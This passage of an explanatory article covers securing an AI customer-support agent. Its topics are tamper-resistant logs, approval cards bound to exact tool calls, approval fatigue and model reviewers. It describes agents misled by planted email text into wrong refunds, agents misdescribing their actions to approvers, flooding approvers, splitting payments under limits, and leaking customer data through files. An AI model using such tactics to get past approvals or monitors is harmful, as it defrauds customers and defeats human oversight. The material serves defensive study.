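Recording more detail doesn't turn an inference into an observation. Wang and colleagues advise keeping one record per step and putting the remaining effort into making runs repeatable. For the shop, that means saving the model version, its settings, the full context, every tool result and any random state.

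The log also needs protection. In the survey's comparison, no observability or provenance system had a reported way to detect later changes to its records. The shop should at least write the log from outside the agent, to storage the agent can't edit. A digital signature over the order of the entries and the links between them could reveal a deletion without exposing customers' data, although it wouldn't correct a mistaken inference.

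A complete log also contains private emails, account numbers and possibly passwords, so the shop should limit who can read it and how long it is kept. The shop should keep the record of a note's origin for at least as long as the agent can use the note. Deleting everything after two weeks would be too soon, because the kettle refund happens after three.

### Using the records

NeuroTaint audits a run after the agent has acted, so it can't recover a refund already sent. But the audit took about 0.25 seconds per run on average. If the shop sent its refunds in one batch each night, it could audit the runs first and hold any suspicious refunds.

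The records are most useful after an incident. When customer 58 complains that the kettle refund never arrived, the shop can trace the account number back from the refund to the note to the email. It can then follow the graph forward from the email to find other refunds that depended on it and any later notes that repeat the false one.

Over many runs, the graph also shows which sinks untrusted text reaches most often, and the shop can put its strictest limits there. If text from emails never legitimately reaches the script runner, a rule against that flow would block little useful work.

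Staff can also compare the flagged flows with the shop's policies. The refund without a photo passed the refund function's checks because the amount and account were correct. If staff keep finding such refunds in the audit, the shop can change the function to require a photo on file before it pays.

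## Approval by people and by other models

A strict photo rule will also block some honest refunds, for example when a customer has thrown away the broken kettle. The shop therefore needs somebody who can allow exceptions. Many agents handle this by pausing for approval before an action. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey, found such a pause in 15 of 21 production systems, most of which ask about one command or call at a time.

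Suppose the support agent asks a staff member, "Refund the damaged parcel on order A1042?" The staff member clicks yes, and the call sends 2,000 euros to ACC-7731. The staff member approved the model's description of the call, which didn't match what the call did.

### What an approval has to guarantee

*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) argues that an approval protects an action only if it meets two conditions: a compromised agent cannot produce it, and it commits to exactly the action that executes. A "yes" typed into the agent's own chat fails the first condition, because anyone who can write in that chat can supply it. The paper cites a case from *Agents of Chaos* in which two agents rightly distrusted an email, then checked it by asking the possibly compromised account to confirm its own identity.

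European payment law already applies similar conditions to people paying online. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), the payer must see the amount and the payee, and the code that authorises the payment must be specific to both. If either changes, the code becomes invalid. Other articles of the regulation have counterparts for agents too:

| Property | What it means for an agent | Nearest payment rule |
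|---|---|---|
| Independence | The agent cannot read, forge or answer the approval | A breach of one element, such as a password, must not compromise the others |
| Approval binding | The action that executes is exactly the one shown and approved | The code is specific to the amount and payee |
| Trusted display | Code outside the agent's control builds what the approver reads, using the call itself | The payer sees the amount and payee, and the bank protects that display from tampering |
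| Single use | One approval allows at most one execution | The bank accepts each code once |
| Limits on request volume | The agent cannot win approval by asking again and again | The bank blocks access after at most five failed attempts in a row |

Approval of an agent's calls should cover every argument of every call. The amount and payee cover most of what matters in a bank transfer, but an email also has a body, attachments and perhaps hidden recipients. The payment rule would be too loose even for some refunds, because the code for a batch of payments only has to be specific to the total and the list of payees. If the shop sent its refunds in one nightly batch, somebody could swap two customers' amounts without invalidating the code.

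The approval steps in common toolkits often lack these properties. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten toolkits and could measure binding in eight approval mechanisms. Three passed, and one resisted misuse of its interface but not changes to its stored sessions. In the other four, something other than the approver could change the call after approval. None of the seven toolkits in which they could measure flooding limited the number of requests within a run. These results are for default settings, and a careful developer can close several of the gaps.

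### From a tool call to a signature

Kodathala and colleagues built a reference design called ASU, short for Agent Step-Up. It runs on a gateway, a separate machine that every consequential call has to pass through. It would handle the 2,000-euro refund in these steps:

1. **Standardise the call.** The gateway writes a description $\Delta$ of the call, with the tool, the kind of effect, every argument and every recipient. It puts $\Delta$ into a standard format, so that the same description always produces the same text, and calculates a short fingerprint called a digest:

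$$h = H(\mathrm{JCS}(\Delta)).$$

   Here JCS is the standard format and $H$ is the hash function SHA-256.

2. **Draw the card.** Trusted code on the gateway builds an approval card from $\Delta$ and sends it to the user's phone. The agent never handles the card.

3. **Sign the digest.** If the user approves, the phone signs a value that combines $h$ with the approval's identifier and a single-use number. It signs with a passkey, a secret key that the phone holds.

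4. **Run the stored call.** The agent retries with the approval's identifier. The gateway marks the approval as used and executes its own stored copy of the call. If the agent sends different arguments this time, the gateway refuses.

Shu's witness also tied an approval to an exact action, but the system issued it without proving that a person had seen anything. In ASU, anyone with the user's public key can check that the user's phone signed a given digest.

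An attacker may choose some of the text on the approval card, so the card follows strict rules. Its title lists every recipient, including anyone blind-copied on an email. It makes invisible characters visible, shortens very long values with a warning, and separates argument names chosen by the agent from its own labels. The agent's explanation appears, if at all, in a collapsed box marked as untrusted.

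Kodathala and colleagues used Tamarin, a program that checks security protocols, to prove that ASU binds approvals and uses each one only once. The binding proof assumes that the user decides from the trusted part of the card, that only the phone's owner can register its first key, and that the page displaying the card is honest. The last assumption is needed because the phone signs the value without displaying it.

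A faithful card can still leave out what the approver needs to know. "PAY 2,000 euros to ACC-7731" is an accurate title, but a staff member who doesn't remember the customer's account has nothing to compare it with. The shop's gateway should add a line from the payment records:

```
PAY 2,000 euros to ACC-7731
From shop records: order A1042 cost 40 euros, paid from ACC-2210
Agent's explanation (untrusted): Refund for damaged parcel
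```

### Results with simulated approvers and models

Kodathala and colleagues ran the ASU tests with language models and with programs that imitate approvers, but without human subjects. Their results therefore show what each kind of card lets an approver notice, not how often people would notice it.

One test replayed 609 task-attack combinations from AgentDojo with an agent that lied about its actions. A simulated approver compared the action shown on an approval card with the action the task required. The attack success rate was 0.54 when the agent wrote the card and 0.03 with ASU's card. The attacks that still succeeded with ASU's card all used actions that the policy allowed without approval. The simulated approver was more careful than a person would be, so 0.03 is close to the best possible result.

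A second simulated approver treated the agent's explanation as true whenever it was on screen. For this approver, ASU's card was no better than the agent's own, with a success rate of 0.54 for both. Removing the explanation reduced the rate to 0.05. The shop could therefore leave the explanation off its cards. The order number and the shop's records already give the staff member enough to decide.

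Binding each approval to its action solved a different problem, that of attackers changing or reusing an action after it was approved. Four such attacks succeeded every time when the approval was not tied to the action, and none succeeded against ASU with a fairly attentive simulated approver. ASU's design blocks three of the four regardless of how attentive the approver is. The fourth tried to extend an earlier permission to a new recipient, and a careless approver still let attacks of this kind through.

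Kodathala and colleagues also asked 15 current language models to act as approvers. Each model judged 23 attacks and 11 harmless requests that resembled attacks, first from the agent's description and then from the card. In one case, the agent emailed a report as requested but added a blind copy to a stranger. All 15 models approved the email based on the agent's description, which left out the blind copy, but refused it when they read the card.

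Across all the attacks, the detection rate rose from 0.30 with the agent's description to 0.98 with the card. The models also refused 16% of the harmless requests with the card and none with the description. Most of these refusals came from a flaw in the test, which had placeholders where the message bodies should have been. The models gave the placeholder as the reason for 88 of the 103 refusals, and without those the rate would have been about 2%. The test had only eleven harmless requests, which is too few to predict how often such a model would delay the shop's real refunds.

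Showing the card on a separate phone gave the same result as showing it on the agent's own machine in every AgentDojo test and in 137 of 140 scripted comparisons. The other three differed because only the phone version offered an option to approve similar calls in advance. But none of the experiments let the attacker take over the machine's screen, which is what a separate phone protects against. The phone also provides the signature that an outsider can check.

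The option to approve similar calls lets a user who has approved one payment allow later ones to the same account, up to a fixed amount. In the attack that tried to extend such a permission to a new recipient, the option reduced the success rate from 0.20 to 0.00 for the fairly attentive approver. It raised the rate from 0.30 to 0.70 for the careless approver, because one careless click approved several later actions.

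Flooding an approver with repeated requests remains a serious weakness, because each request is another chance for the approver to make a mistake. ASU allows one waiting card per session and locks the agent out after three refusals. An agent that kept asking still got a harmful action approved 45% to 60% of the time, compared with 100% without the limits. These rates depend on error rates that the researchers assumed, but any limit that allows several attempts will have this problem to some extent.

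### The Verifiable Action Card

A web browser makes it harder to tie an approval to the action it covers, because a page can change between the approval and the click. *The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) describes an approval card for agents that operate a browser. Trusted code reads the recipient, amount and destination from the form the agent is about to submit, and ignores the label on the button. The card appears in the browser's own interface, where the page can't alter it, and refusal is the default. When the form is sent, the browser compares critical fields such as the recipient and amount with the approved values and stops the submission if they differ.

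ASU avoids that comparison by storing the whole call and running the stored copy. This protects every argument, whereas a change to a field outside the Verifiable Action Card's list might go undetected. However, the browser design needs no second device or signature, and it works on websites with no special support for agents.

Across five models, 78% of attacks succeeded with no approval step, 72% with an ordinary approval prompt and none with the card. The ordinary prompt barely helped because it repeated the button's label, which the attacker had written. The agents completed 78% of legitimate tasks with the card, about the same as without it.

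The zero depends partly on how Irshad and colleagues simulated the approver, which refused every action that the card marked as high-risk. The test therefore shows that the card marked the attacks correctly, but it did not measure whether people would heed the warning. The card marks a payment as high-risk unless the user mentioned both the amount and any outside recipient. This worked in the tests because users named those details in the legitimate tasks that needed them. The staff member's request about order A1042 names neither, which was also a difficulty for PACE. The card would mark even the correct 40-euro refund as high-risk unless the shop let it accept details from the order database.

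### When each step is allowed but the result is not

An approval card can describe an action accurately and still hide a problem that began earlier. Suppose a staff member asks the agent to send the courier the number of damaged parcels, but no customer details. Planted text leads the agent to copy customers' addresses into `report.csv`. The agent then asks permission to send `report.csv` to the courier. The tool, the recipient and the file name are all acceptable, but sending the file breaks the staff member's instruction.

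Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative authorization failure. Their remedy, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, uses the trusted event record described earlier to track how each file was made. As with labels in information-flow control, a file inherits the origins of all its inputs.

The approval screen quotes the user's original restriction and shows the exact action pending. A single sentence directly above the decision buttons connects the action to its history. For the courier, it might read, "The attachment contains data from customer address records, and this action would send it to the courier." The screen does not label the action a violation, so the reviewer still has to compare the sentence with the restriction.

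Hossain and colleagues tested the screen with 80 unpaid volunteers recruited through social media. Each volunteer used one of four screens and made 12 decisions, for a total of 960. Half of the requests were harmful.

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
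| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The restriction and a full log in time order as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised as a ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts at all. It is uncertain whether the ledger adds anything beyond the log, which contains the same facts. After adjustment, the share of harmful requests that people approved was 7.9 percentage points lower with the ledger (95% interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher). When a violation depended on a link across several steps, the ledger and the log did equally badly, and people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with each. One sentence may be too short to explain such a chain.

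In a test where every second request was harmful, volunteers approved about a quarter of the harmful ones, even with the best screen. Staff who see one harmful request a month would probably be less alert.

The system can also use the same record to block actions without asking anybody, and this had a larger effect. In tests with two small models, automatic blocking reduced runs with a harmful result from 52 to 6 out of 120 for one model, and from 58 to 7 for the other. Each model completed four fewer legitimate runs out of 120. The system also blocked actions when its record was incomplete, so legitimate completion fell to 76.7% when the researchers removed part of the record. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending those unclear cases to a person, with a note of what is missing.

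An agent could also split one large payment into pieces too small to need approval. ASU's standard policy therefore requires a new approval after five actions or $200 within ten minutes, whatever the user has approved before. In the tests, splitting always succeeded without this kind of limit and never with it. The shop's refund function already limits the total for each order, but it would need a daily limit to catch many small refunds on different orders.

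### What a 93% approval rate shows

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of its coding agent accept 93% of permission prompts. Even a perfectly careful user would approve nearly everything, since most commands in ordinary programming are harmless. A high approval rate therefore doesn't prove approval fatigue, the loss of attention that comes from answering too many requests, although people often cite it as proof. The rate also doesn't show whether users catch harmful requests. If 1,000 prompts included ten harmful ones, a 93% approval rate would mean 70 refusals, which could include all ten or none of them.

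Measuring how often people approve harmful requests requires knowing which requests were harmful. In a test described in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session but about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. This drop is much better evidence of fatigue than the overall approval rate, for which the same source gives a newer figure of 97%.

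Anthropic's automatic reviewer, a model that judges each action before it runs, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers caught six of the 116 it missed, so requiring both to approve would have raised detection only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at risk, and people might be more careful with their own projects. Anthropic also ran the comparison to justify making the automatic reviewer the default in its product. Still, the gap is so large that the reviewer would probably catch more than people do on routine prompts.

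Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they stopped reviewing because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information. The study warns that repeated approval may be a habit rather than a sign of growing trust. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had allowed actions automatically. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, often because it showed a command without its effect on the files.

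Users seem to review plans more carefully than individual permission requests. Anthropic reports that they reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, compared with 3% of the requests. Some of those rejections may be about taste rather than danger, but people can at least judge a plan. The shop could ask a staff member to approve "refund order A1042 in full and apologise" once, then apply fixed limits to the calls that carry it out.

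### Rules that postpone the decision

People might do better if they decided what to allow before a task put them under pressure. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised an imaginary assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying travel insurance or reading private messages. One group was asked to approve every action, and a second group answered only the requests that a model passed on. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money.

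The group with rules did worst. It blocked 39.6% of the unrequested actions, compared with 59.6% for people who reviewed every action and 53.9% for those with a model's help. It did worse because 114 of its 140 rules were "ask", which only postponed the decision. When asked later, people in this group approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions, compared with 40.3% in the group that reviewed every action.

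Yan can't say why the approval rate was higher. Writing the rules may have made people feel protected, but their ratings of how much control they had did not differ reliably from the other groups'. Some of the third group joined later without random assignment, although the result was similar without them. The unrequested actions were fairly mild and no real money was at stake. Still, the test shows that "ask" is not a cautious middle setting if the person usually says yes. For private data, "never" would have blocked every unrequested action and no requested ones, yet 23 of the 35 people in the group chose "ask".

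### Choosing between a rule, a model and a person

A fixed rule is the best choice wherever software can look up the facts. Comparing a refund with the order's price takes no judgement, and repetition doesn't make the comparison less reliable. Under the European payment regulation, for example, a bank may skip the extra check for a remote payment of up to 30 euros, as long as the payments since the last check total no more than 100 euros or number no more than five. It may also skip the check for a payee on the customer's trusted list, but must apply it when the customer changes that list. Likewise, in the shop, a refund to the account that paid for the order needs no approval, but a change to that account does.

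A model is useful where the decision depends on meaning and there are too many cases for people to read. Anthropic's automatic reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The company removes the agent's own explanations, so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision, and tool results, so that planted text can't reach it. A quick first pass flags anything doubtful, and a slower pass reasons about the flagged actions. In the original tests, this combination gave the following error rates:

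| Test set | Size | Error | First pass only | Both passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions by Anthropic staff's agents | 10,000 | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real actions that went beyond the user's wishes | 52 | Harmful action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Invented attempts to send data out | 1,000 | Harmful action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The 17% error rate is the most relevant one for an agent that makes mistakes without an attacker involved, but it is based on 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had consented to. For example, it treated "clean up the PR", a request to tidy a proposed code change, as permission to overwrite the project's history.

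This design would work poorly for the refund example. The reviewer doesn't receive tool results, so it would lack the price of order A1042 (40 euros) and the account that paid for it. It might flag a 2,000-euro refund as suspicious, but the refund function can check the amount and the account directly.

Clear instructions make model approvers more reliable. Beno (2026), in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, tested 22 specialised decision models and two general ones on 2,643 tool calls. Adding examples of what each rule does and doesn't cover raised the share of violations that one model caught from 89.3% to 98.2%. The share of 252 harmless actions that it interrupted fell from 30.6% to 4.8%. The calls were synthetic, and Beno works for a company that sells approval software, but almost all the models improved. The shop could give its model approver a few pairs of examples,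 such as an apology that promises nothing and one that promises a payment.

A model could also screen replies so that a person reads only the ones it flags. Suppose the agent drafts 1,000 replies in a month and ten of them contain a harmful promise. If Anthropic's measured rates held for replies, which nobody has tested, the model would flag about eight of the ten and about four of the harmless ones. A staff member would then read about 12 replies instead of 1,000, but about two harmful replies would still go out unread.

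For the support agent, the division could look like this:

| Action | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Refund up to the order's price, to the paying account, with a photo on file | A rule allows it, within a daily total |
| Refund above the price or to another account | A rule refuses it |
| Refund without a photo | A person, using a card with the order's details |
| Reply to a customer | A model, which passes doubtful replies to a person |

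Anthropic makes a similar distinction and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. That only helps if the reviewer stays attentive, which the shop can check with a version of Anthropic's test. Its software can occasionally send staff a refund card with an obviously wrong account and no payment behind it. If staff approve too many of these, the shop should send them fewer requests or replace some with rules.
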